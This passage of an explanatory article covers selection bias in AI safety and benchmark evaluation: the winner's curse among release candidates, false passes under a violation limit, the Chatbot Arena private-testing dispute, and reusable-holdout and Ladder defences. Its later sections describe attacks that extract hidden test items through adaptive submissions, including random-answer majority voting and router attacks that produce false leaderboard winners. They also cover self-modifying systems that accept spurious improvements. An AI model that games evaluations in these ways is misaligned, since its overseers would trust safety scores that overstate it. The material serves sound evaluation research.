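Suppose the twelve true rates are spread around a mean of 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest measured rate is then about 2.6% on average, 2.4 points below the mean. By the formula, 46% of that advantage is real, so the chosen candidate's true rate is about 3.9%. The developer has gained 1.1 points of safety by choosing it, but the score overstates the gain by 1.3 points.

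If the true rates differ by only 0.3 points, the real share falls to 7%. Snapshots saved close together in one training run could easily be that similar. Luck then decides the winner almost entirely. Choosing the wrong candidate does little harm because they are all nearly the same, so the danger is in trusting the winning score.

*Winner's curse* has more than one definition. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes two. The first is the gap between the winner's estimate and its own true value. The second is the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option. In the example with a spread of 1 point, the truly safest of the twelve candidates has an average rate of about 3.4%, so the winner's score is 1.3 points too low by the first definition and 0.8 by the second. The first is more useful for a release decision, because users will get the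 candidate the developer chose.

### Scoring every candidate on the same prompts

The developer in fact gives all twelve candidates the same 400 prompts. If the set happens to contain unusually easy prompts, every candidate looks safer than it is, so their errors are correlated. Part of each error is now common to all the candidates and part belongs to one of them. With a correlation of r between any two candidates, the error of candidate i is

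e·( √r·C + √(1 − r)·Zᵢ ),

where C is the luck that all candidates share and Zᵢ is candidate i's own luck, both standard normal. Since C moves every score by the same amount, it cannot affect who wins. Only the second part produces selection bias, which therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). With r = 0.5 and twelve equal candidates at 5%, the expected winning score is 5 − 0.707 × 1.78, or about 3.7%.

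A correlation of 0.5 is substantial but not extreme. It means that two candidates with 20 expected violations each would share 10 or 11 of them. Hu and Tang measured something similar for rewritten instructions. They found that between 44% and 60% of the noise in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite. The rest was common to all the rewrites because they were tested on the same items and compared with the same incumbent. These figures concern gains over an incumbent rather than raw scores, so they don't determine r for a safety test.

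Testing the candidates on the same prompts also leads to a better choice. In the example with a spread of 1 point, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share of the winner's advantage that is real from 46% to 63% and lowers the winner's expected true rate from 3.9% to 3.7%.

But the shared luck C remains. It averages zero over many possible sets of prompts, but the developer has only one set. With r = 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.77 points, so about one set in six will make all twelve candidates look at least 0.77 points safer than they are. The developer can't detect this by comparing the candidates, because it shifts all their scores equally.

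What shared prompts do well is reveal which of two candidates is safer. Suppose candidate X complies with 14 of the 400 requests and candidate Y with 22, a difference of 2 points. A paired comparison ignores the requests that both refuse or both comply with, and uses only the *discordant* ones, on which the two behave differently. If q is the share of discordant items and d is the difference in rates, the standard error of the difference is

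√( (q − d²) / n ).

The same totals can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how far the violations overlap:

| Both comply | Only X complies | Only Y complies | Standard error of the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 10 | 0.86 points | 0.04 |
| 4 | 10 | 18 | 1.32 points | 0.18 |

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test. If X and Y were equally safe, each discordant item would be as likely to count against one as against the other, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses split 10 to 2, or more unevenly, about 4% of the time, whereas a split of 18 to 10 or more uneven in 28 tosses is quite ordinary. Total scores can't distinguish these two cases, so the developer should keep each candidate's result on every item. If the developer had tested X and Y on separate sets of prompts, the standard error would have been 1.46 points.

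The p-value of 0.04 is valid only if the developer decided to compare X and Y before seeing any scores. Twelve candidates make 66 pairs, and the pair with the widest gap will often look significant by chance. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several candidates and then testing it on the same items invalidates the test's stated error rate. Beating Y also doesn't show that X is within the 4% limit, because the prompts may have been easy for both.

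### How a safety limit lets unsafe candidates through

Under the developer's actual rule, a candidate needs a measured violation rate within the 4% limit, not the lowest rate of all the candidates. A candidate with a true rate of 5% has a 21.4% chance of passing by the exact binomial calculation, which might be a tolerable risk for a single candidate.

With twelve candidates at 5% and independent scores, an average of 2.6 will pass, and the probability that at least one passes is

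1 − (1 − 0.214)¹² = 94.5%.

This is the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of wrongly passing at least one unacceptable candidate among all those tested. The developer ought to keep the incumbent in this situation, but it will almost always find a candidate to release. Candidates further above the limit are each less likely to pass, but the risk still adds up when many are tested. A candidate with a true rate of 6% passes only 5.1% of the time, yet at least one of twelve such candidates passes 47% of the time.

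Scoring all the candidates on the same prompts makes it less likely that any pass falsely, but it doesn't remove the problem. With a correlation of 0.5 and the normal model above, the chance that at least one of the twelve 5% candidates passes falls from 94.5% to about 67%. The average number that pass is still 2.6, because each candidate's own chance hasn't changed. The false passes now cluster, with several on an easy set of prompts and none on a hard one. A developer who sees half a dozen candidates pass together may be reassured, though they could all have passed because the prompts happened to be easy.

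A false pass also comes with a misleading score. Among candidates with a true violation rate of 5%, those that pass average 14.2 violations, or a measured rate of 3.6%, which looks to readers like a pass with a little to spare. The measured rate is too low because the limit discards unlucky scores and keeps lucky ones, even though the developer hasn't looked for the lowest rate.

### Why a trade-off makes false passes worse

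So far none of the candidates has been worth releasing. Suppose instead that six of the twelve have a true violation rate of 3% and a capability of 66, and the other six have a true violation rate of 5% and a capability of 72. The developer measures capability well enough to tell 66 from 72. It will release the most capable candidate whose measured violation rate is 4% or less.

Each of the safer candidates passes 90.2% of the time, so an acceptable choice is almost always available. But the developer will take it only if all six more capable candidates fail. If the scores are independent, that happens with probability 0.786⁶, or 23.5%, so the rule selects an unacceptable candidate 76.5% of the time.

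Other ways of choosing from the same twelve give very different results:

| How the developer chooses | Probability of an unacceptable choice |
|---|---|
| Lowest measured violation rate | under 3% |
| At random among those that pass | about 18% |
| Most capable among those that pass | 76.5% |

The middle row shows what would happen if capability were unrelated to safety. Preferring the more capable candidate would then be a random pick with respect to safety, and because most candidates that pass are the safer ones, the developer would usually get one of them. When the more capable candidates are less safe, a single false pass among the six more capable ones is enough to make the developer release an unacceptable model. Correlated errors reduce the probability of an unacceptable choice somewhat, to about 55% under the capability rule when r = 0.5.

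The size of the capability gap doesn't affect these probabilities. If the less safe candidates scored 67 rather than 72, the developer would still choose any of them that passed, and would exceed its own limit for one extra point.

In this example, always choosing the candidate with the lowest measured rate nearly eliminates unacceptable choices, but it gives up six points of capability even if one of the more capable candidates does meet the limit. When a developer tries many candidates and then prefers the capable ones, a limit on the *measured* rate does not limit the true rate to the same value. These calculations do not show that safety limits are a bad idea.

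### How large the bias is in practice

The arithmetic above uses invented true rates. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the bias on 14 real benchmarks, most of which test coding, customer service or instruction following. They drew many smaller samples of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the top model's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess down to estimate the bias at the full benchmark's size. Each sampled task included every model's result, so the method keeps the correlations that come from scoring the models on the same tasks.

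The estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded 1 point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The largest overstatement was on a test with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two of the 173 entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimated the overstatement at 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. On a test of customer service for a telecoms company, one model led by a wide margin, and correcting for the overstatement lowered its score of 98.25% by only 0.18 points. Luck matters most when the top scores are close, as they usually are among candidates from the same developer.

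Xu and colleagues also checked their estimates more directly. They split each benchmark in half at random 200 times, picked the winner on one half, and scored it on the other. On average across the benchmarks, the winner scored 2.38 points lower on the second half, and their correction reduced this gap to 0.73 points. Half a benchmark has about 1.4 times the bias of a full one, so 2.38 overstates the problem for the full tests. The check is still convincing because the second half had no part in choosing the winner. It covers only luck in which tasks were selected, and leaves out leaked questions and the randomness of a model's answers.

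Hu and Tang studied smaller contests, closer to a developer's choice among its own versions. They built a loop in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. The main experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: TREC, which sorts questions into 50 types; Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types; and GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Hu and Tang then measured the actual effect of each change on another 600 items that the loop never used.

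Hu and Tang tested the theory directly for a single round, using runs in which they had scored every rewrite on the 600 held-out items. They split those items into a simulated selection set and a remainder, chose each round's best rewrite on the selection set, and measured its advantage on the remainder. With 16 selection items, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its advantage over the other rewrites, depending on the model and task. The normal model predicted this share with an average error of 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used the actual spread of effects instead of a normal curve cut the error to 0.034. Some inputs to the predictions came from the same data, so the match is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast would be.

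A harder test used a prior estimate from separate pilot runs. It covered 72 changes that the loops adopted in their first round, before any earlier choice had used the selection set. With 16 items, the benefit of these changes was overstated by 9.1 points on average, against a predicted 9.0. The average overstatement was 3.2 points with 64 items (predicted 3.8) and 0.1 points with 256 items (predicted 1.3). Predictions were much less accurate within single settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, the average overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, but that average was based on only four changes.

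Hu and Tang planned the main study in writing before the first run. Each loop ran for 20 rounds, with eight repetitions for each combination of model and task. With a selection set of 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on the held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On GSM8K it made no clear difference, probably because there was little to gain. Stricter rules for adopting a change did not improve the final results.

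These gaps include the effects of reusing the same items for 20 rounds, so they are not simply 20 times the bias of a single choice. After the first round, the measured benefit of each adopted change exceeded its true benefit by less than the single-round model implies, 5.2 points instead of 9.7 with 16 items. Hu and Tang suggest that an incumbent that won by luck is hard to beat on the same items because a challenger must also overcome that luck.

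Reported and real gains differed most when a model started from an instruction that was already good. The table compares such loops, run with the newer Qwen3.5-4B, to GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. GEPA started from a one-sentence instruction. The last column gives the share of the reported gain that remained on the 600 held-out items.

| Method and task | Selection items | Reported gain | Held-out gain | Share that survived |
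|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 16 | +14.8 | −1.5 | none |
| Loop, TREC | 256 | +6.0 | +4.6 | 77% |
| Loop, Banking77 | 16 | +11.7 | +0.2 | 2% |
| Loop, Banking77 | 256 | +3.6 | +2.0 | 56% |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | +38.8 | +19.2 | 49% |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | +15.9 | +18.9 | all |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | +18.8 | +1.2 | 6% |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | +2.9 | +1.2 | 41% |

Each row averages only five or eight runs, and Hu and Tang added half of the loop runs after seeing the first results. The smaller gains are too uncertain for their percentages to mean much. Still, with 16 items, a loop could appear to gain more than ten points without improving at all.

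A developer would use more than 16 safety prompts before a release, but even 400 can leave a bias larger than the difference the developer needs to detect. With twelve equal candidates and independent scores, 400 prompts give a bias of 1.7 points, while an acceptable harmful compliance rate of 4% and an unacceptable rate of 5% differ by only 1 point. The percentages from the experiments cannot simply be carried over to a safety test, because the experiments changed instructions rather than weights and measured accuracy on short tasks rather than harmful compliance.

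### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public site where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site scores the models from these votes with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates a model's strength from how often it wins and against which models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published the score of only one. In comparisons collected between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. The team disclosed that several members worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

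Their argument is the same as the one about the lowest of twelve scores, but applied to the highest. If each score contains some noise, the highest of N scores has a higher expected value than any one of them, so a company that may publish only its best result has an advantage over one that submits a single model.

They tested this on the site itself by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had reached the final round of Cohere's own selection. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

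LMArena, the site's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company exploits this noise when it publishes the better of two scores. The intervals extend roughly 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and publishing the better of two identical copies' scores would overstate the model's score by about 6 points on average. A single experiment with two copies can show that such gaps occur, but not how large they usually are.

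The two sides also disagree about the effect of testing many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from twenty in its main text. LMArena objects that the researchers drew the simulated scores from normal distributions whose variance they had chosen arbitrarily. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena puts the true effect an order of magnitude lower. It estimates that the best of 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

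Much of the disagreement comes from mixing luck with quality. For the best of ten scores to be 100 points above the average, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times the noise in the Aya experiment. Noise alone could not produce that spread, so the versions would have to differ greatly in quality, and most of the winner's advantage would be real. LMArena is right that helping a company find its best model is a proper use of a benchmark. Its estimate of 11 points is a better guide to the winner's curse alone, but it applies to scores based on many votes. With scores as noisy as those of the Aya models, the best of 50 identical copies would gain about 24 points.

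Singh and colleagues also complain that only some companies knew they could test many versions, an objection that doesn't depend on how much of the gain is luck. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for. Whoever is right about access, a company that tests several versions can expect a higher published score than an equally good competitor that tests one.

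LMArena's most important point is that votes keep arriving after a model's release. These votes had no part in the choice, so the bias fades as they accumulate. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The site is now called Arena, and its policy is to label any score from pre-release votes preliminary until the model has enough fresh ones (Arena, 2026). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* confirms that companies may still test several versions in private.

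A fixed suite does not keep providing new evidence. If the invented developer's chosen candidate scored 3.3% on the 400 prompts because the prompts happened to suit it, running them again will give nearly the same result.

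## Using the same test suite round after round

A developer usually scores its candidates, builds new ones in response to the results, and scores those on the same suite. Because the first results partly reflect luck, the new candidates are partly a response to luck too. This adaptive reuse can bias the scores much more than picking the best of a fixed group does, even if the test items stay secret and never enter the training data.

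### How scores reveal hidden items

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case. In a quiz of 400 true-or-false questions with a secret answer key, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 400 lists of random answers, one at a time, and learn only the total score of each. The contestant would then discard every list that scored below half and answer each question in a final entry with the most common answer among the remaining lists. Each remaining list matches the key on about eight more questions than chance would predict, and the majority vote combines these advantages. The final entry would get about 71% right, although the contestant would still get only 50% on new questions.

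The overstatement in this attack grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. Growth is far slower when all k candidates exist before anyone sees a score. The probability that any of their measured rates is off by more than ε is then at most

2k·e^(−2nε²).

With 400 prompts and 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of error of 8.8 percentage points for twelve candidates and 11.6 for 1,200. It overstates the error for rates near 4%, but the margin grows by only a third when there are a hundred times as many candidates. The formula no longer applies once the developer designs candidates in response to earlier scores.

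Developers can unintentionally do something similar to the quiz attack. Suppose an engineer tries forty small edits to the system prompt, none of which makes any real difference, and combines the ones that were followed by fewer violations. Those edits happened to suit these 400 prompts, so the combined version may look much safer on them but be no safer for users. The inflated scores of Hu and Tang's self-rewriting loops are a real example.

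### Giving less feedback

The two classical remedies let a developer keep using hidden items but restrict what it learns from them.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a *reusable holdout*. The analyst can freely study one set of data, but only an algorithm called Thresholdout can access a second, hidden set, the holdout. In the invented case, the engineers could inspect results on a set of development prompts, and the 400 prompts would stay hidden. When an engineer submits a candidate, Thresholdout compares its violation rates on the two sets. If the rates are close, the engineer learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, the candidate has probably overfitted the development prompts, and the engineer gets a noisy answer instead of an exact figure.

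A report that the rates agree reveals very little about the hidden items, because the engineer already knew the development score. When the rates disagree, the noise protects the hidden items. Adding noise this way comes from *differential privacy*, a method designed to protect personal records by limiting how much any single record can affect an algorithm's output. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as the engineer does not overfit too often.

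They also give a simpler argument that does not need noise. If all the answers so far fit into h bits, there are at most 2^h possible sequences of answers. For any one sequence, the next candidate does not depend on the hidden items, so an ordinary statistical test of it is valid. If that test gives a wrong result with probability β, the developer's overall risk of error is at most 2^h·β. Ten pass-or-fail answers allow 1,024 sequences, so the test has to be about a thousand times stricter to give the same protection. That is demanding but possible. If the developer reads a full list of failures after each run, there is no useful guarantee of this kind.

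Blum and Hardt's remedy for leaderboards is the *Ladder*. If a submission beats the best published score by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, the results for five successive candidates might be as follows.

| Submission | Violations in 400 | Measured rate | Published rate |
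|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 18 | 4.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 15 | 3.75% | 4% |
| 4 | 14 | 3.5% | 4% |
| 5 | 11 | 2.75% | 3% |

The developer never learns that the second candidate did slightly better than the first, so it cannot build on a difference that may be due to chance. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of η, the published score can improve at most about 1/η times, regardless of the number of submissions. This limits the number of possible feedback histories. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n test items, the error in the best score so far is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3), and that no method can do better than order (log k / n)^(1/2).

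These guarantees are weak for small tests. For twelve candidates and 400 prompts, (log k / n)^(1/3) is 0.18, or 18 percentage points before any constant factor, which is far too large to enforce a 4% limit. The Ladder did much better in experiments than this worst case suggests. When Blum and Hardt ran the random-answer attack in a simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, the scores on an ordinary leaderboard soon became strongly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed small.

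They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, and the Ladder's ranking nearly matched the site's. For these experiments they used a version that sets its own margin. It publishes a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference, a fairly lenient test that they describe as a heuristic.

A test suite is harder to protect when several teams share it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if a participant controls several accounts, the number of test items sufficient for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five teams inside one company that query the same suite separately and share their results are much like one participant with five accounts.

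The Ladder also tracks only the lowest violation rate so far, but the invented developer wants the most capable candidate within the limit. That candidate is often not the safest, so it might never get a published safety score.

### Reassuring evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers reused some well-known tests for years without these safeguards, and the damage seems to have been small. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new versions of two image-recognition tests, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They drew images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and scored a decade's worth of models on the new images.

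Every model did worse on the new tests, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Chance could not explain the ImageNet drop, because the new test had 10,000 images, enough to keep sampling error to about one point. The remaining explanations were that researchers had adapted their models to the old images or that the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues separated these by comparing models with one another. If adaptation were the cause, later models should have lost more, because their designers had more earlier results to learn from. In fact, accuracy on the new ImageNet images closely followed

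new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

A slope above 1 means that gains on the old test corresponded to slightly larger gains on the new one. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while that of the best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also recovered almost exactly the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest new images, which suggests that small differences in how people selected the images caused most of the drop.

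This is good evidence that reuse did not mislead researchers about which model was better. But a correct ranking doesn't show that a model meets a safety limit, which depends on the absolute rate. If a new set of harmful prompts were harder in the same way, all twelve candidates might keep their order and still exceed 4%.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, had a cleaner comparison. Kaggle divides each competition's test data into a public part, used for scores during the contest, and a private part, used for the final result. The division is normally random, so consistently better scores on the public part are a sign of adaptation to it. They examined 120 competitions, including 34 scored by accuracy, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

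In all but one of the 34, public and private accuracy rose together almost one for one. The exception had not split its data properly at random. Among the top tenth of submissions, where adaptation should be worst, the effects were typically under one percentage point. Large gaps were more common than chance would produce, particularly among the top submissions, so some adaptation may well have occurred. But the tests were often so big that even a tiny effect was statistically detectable.

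The size of those tests limits how much they can reassure a safety team. The most popular of the accuracy competitions had almost 250,000 public test cases and about 35,000 submissions. Two of the few competitions with large gaps among the top submissions had very small tests, one with 90 public cases and the other with about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. A suite of 400 prompts, some rewordings of each other, is closer to those two.

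Blum and Hardt offer the usual explanation for why reuse does so little harm. Researchers who use a test only to see whether their latest model is clearly better than the previous best, and ignore smaller differences, are in effect running the Ladder themselves. This explanation is plausible for a contest with one score, but less obviously right for a developer with a dozen safety categories, an over-refusal test and several measures of capability.

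### When there are several ways to be best

In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) examine that case. They represent each model by a *profile*, a list of its average losses on d criteria. Each loss is between 0 and 1, and lower is better. A user gives the criteria weights that add up to 1, and the leaderboard reports the best weighted score so far, so which model wins can depend on the weights.

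They measure how many winners there can be with a quantity called *frontier capacity*. Take a sequence of profiles b₁, b₂ and so on. The sequence counts at margin γ if every new profile b_t has some allowed weighting w_t under which it beats each earlier profile b_s by at least γ:

w_t·b_s − w_t·b_t ≥ γ.

The frontier capacity is the length of the longest such sequence. Their example has three profiles and two criteria, which could be the violation rate and the over-refusal rate.

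| Profile | Violations | Over-refusals | Weighting that favours it | Its score | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 0.1 | 0.9 | – | – | – |
| b₂ | 0.4 | 0.4 | Half and half | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| b₃ | 0.9 | 0.1 | Over-refusals only | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The second profile wins by 0.1 and the third by 0.3, so the sequence counts at a margin of 0.1. If the leaderboard used only the half-and-half weighting, the three scores would be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the third profile, b₃, would not set a record. When other weightings are allowed, the leaderboard has to reveal b₃'s score, which the Ladder would have withheld.

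With one criterion and a margin of 0.1, a sequence can be no longer than 11. With ten criteria that users may consult only one at a time, the maximum is 101. If users may combine the criteria in any proportions, the maximum grows exponentially with the number of criteria, provided the margin is fixed and small enough.

Capacity matters because an adversary can use each new winner to learn something about the hidden items. Suppose it wants the average of some quantity over those items, such as how often a particular guess about them is right. It builds a model with a profile close to b_t whose losses all shift slightly up or down depending on that average. If the shift is small compared with γ, the model still wins under the weighting w_t, and any accurate report of the winning score reveals the shift and therefore the average. The adversary can repeat this for every profile in the sequence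 and use the results to construct a model that only appears to be good. Allouah and Duchi show that even if the scores are hidden, an adversary can recover the same information, by a form of binary search, from a leaderboard that only names an approximate winner.

Their main result concerns the number of test items needed to keep the best scores accurate over k submissions, at a fixed level of accuracy and confidence. It covers the worst case and assumes the best possible method of answering:

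- for any fixed number of criteria, the number of items grows in proportion to log k;
- once the number of criteria is at least a constant multiple of log k, it grows in proportion to √k.

Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Because log k is small, it doesn't take an enormous number of criteria to reach the regime that requires more prompts. The result leaves out constants, so the hypothetical developer can't use it to calculate how many prompts to write for its three criteria.

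Allouah and Duchi also designed a defence, the *Frontier Ladder*. An ordinary Ladder that checked only the weighting a user had just requested could discard a model that was the best under another weighting. For example, if lower numbers are better and the profile (0, 1) is already on record, a new profile of (1, 0) looks worthless while users care only about the first criterion, but it is clearly better if they later care only about the second.

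The Frontier Ladder therefore keeps a list of profiles and compares each new one with the list under every allowed weighting. It finds the weighting under which the new profile improves most and checks whether that improvement meets the required margin, adding noise to the check. If it does, the algorithm adds noise to the profile itself and puts it on the list; otherwise the list stays the same. It then answers the user's request using only the list. Frontier capacity limits how often the list can grow, and so how much the hidden items can influence later models.

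### An attack on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi attacked archived results from four sets of language-model tests to find out whether the problem could occur in practice. They chose two existing models with complementary strengths and made thousands of *routers*, each with a random rule for deciding which model should answer each prompt. They already had both models' scores on every prompt, so they could score a router without running any model.

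They randomly divided the test items into a reused part and a held-out part, and gave the attacker one of two kinds of feedback on the reused part. With single-score feedback, the attacker learned a router's overall score only when that score set a new record. With Pareto feedback, the attacker learned the whole profile of every router that joined the Pareto frontier of the submissions so far. The attacker then combined promising routers by majority vote, as in the quiz attack. A *false winner* is a final router that ranked first against the genuine models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. The table gives the share of 250 random divisions that produced a false winner.

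| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

None of the final routers came first on the held-out items in any trial, so every first place on the reused items was false. HELM Lite shows most clearly how the extra feedback helps an attacker. The attacker learned the profiles of almost 13,000 routers per trial on average under Pareto feedback, but almost never learned anything under single-score feedback, because a random router hardly ever beat the best genuine model.

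Single-score feedback is also far from safe, with a false-winner rate that averaged 48.5% and was highest on LiveBench, which had the fewest items. These rates come from a leaderboard that published every new record, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with a single score but only to 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but can also hide real improvements.

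This was a deliberate attack that used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, and no ordinary team develops a model by combining random routers. Allouah and Duchi say that their results establish a vulnerability but not how often normal development runs into it. Their results still weaken the usual explanation for the ImageNet and Kaggle findings, because a developer that responds only to clear improvements may still overfit if there are many ways to improve. Experiments that follow real development and check the gains on fresh items could show whether this happens.

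### Accepting one improvement after another

Automated development resembles the attack more closely, since a program can propose and test changes far faster than people can. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the modifications that score well on a fixed evaluation set. Its method, REUSE, is meant to ensure with 95% probability that all the modifications accepted over a whole run are real improvements.

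In each round, the system proposes K candidates. REUSE compares each candidate with the incumbent on the same hidden tasks, using only the tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails, as in McNemar's test. It reports to the system only which candidate it accepted, if any. The system can use separate development data without limit.

Because the feedback is so limited, Sun and colleagues can count every history that might have led to the current candidates. If the system has accepted p changes before round t, there are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose the rounds in which it did so, and K^p ways to choose the winners. (C is the number of combinations.) With a total error probability of α, each comparison in round t gets

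δ = α / [ t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) ].

These allowances add up to at most α over all rounds, candidates and histories. The guarantee therefore accounts for luck within a round, for errors that accumulate over many rounds, and for later candidates that depend on earlier decisions.

The experiment tested REUSE on predicting forest cover type from data about the land. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a prediction program. The experiment was run 30 times with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with 10,000. Every accepted change was judged on another 50,000 examples and counted as false if it brought no improvement there.

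| Method | Final gain, 2,000 examples | Changes accepted per run | False changes in 30 runs | Final gain, 10,000 examples | False changes in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score wins | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| SICA-style | 6.36 | 12.3 | 72 | 6.56 | 62 |
| DGM-style | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 | 4.03 | 18 |
| Elite | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 | 6.85 | 59 |
| Niche-elite | 6.46 | 12.3 | 71 | 6.37 | 44 |
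| PACE-style | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

Gains are in percentage points of accuracy on the held-out examples. The second to fifth methods imitate published systems for automated improvement. The PACE-style method tests each candidate at the 5% significance level, and the Bonferroni-style method divides the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons.

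REUSE accepted far fewer changes than most other methods and finished about as well as the best of them. Its advantage over the Bonferroni-style method with 2,000 examples probably comes from how it divides its error allowance. Large improvements are easiest to find in the early rounds, and REUSE gives each first-round comparison an allowance of 0.0016, about 50 times what an equal division would give.

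The results are less clear on whether false changes do much harm. Accepting the best score led to 75 false changes with 2,000 examples, yet the final system was as good as the one REUSE produced. But the developer had a less accurate picture of its quality, because the evaluation set overstated the final gain by 0.43 points on average, compared with 0.05 for REUSE. The Bonferroni-style method also made no false changes, even though it ignores adaptive dependence, so the experiment doesn't show that REUSE's extra protection was necessary. Sun and colleagues tested one classification task and leave safety criteria to future work.

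The invented developer would find REUSE very hard to satisfy. With twelve candidates in the first round, a new version would have to fix at least ten of the incumbent's violations without adding any. By the tenth round, after two accepted changes, it would have to fix at least 31. An incumbent with a 5% violation rate has about 20 violations on 400 prompts, so even a perfect candidate would fail. The developer could reduce the number of histories by using development prompts to choose one candidate per round before consulting the hidden set. A long series of such decisions would still need a much bigger test.

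### Changing the tasks over time

Replacing the items in an overused test may not be enough if the new ones always test the same skills. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a developer that knows which kinds of task an evaluator uses and concentrates its training on them. Even with an unlimited supply of secret items, the scores would accurately measure only the tested skills, and the model may still be poor at others that matter to society.

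Truong and colleagues, at Stanford and Harvard, model this as a game. If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator draws tasks at random and keeps them secret until the developer has finished, the developer does better to prepare broadly. Each round reveals some of the tasks, however, and the developer gradually learns what to expect. If the evaluator uses k tasks per round from a universe of F tasks, their upper bound on the resulting loss to society after t rounds is proportional to

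kt / (kt + F).

With 400 possible tasks, using four per round brings this fraction to 9% after ten rounds, while using 32 brings it to 44%. Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier, since their variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tasks used per round.

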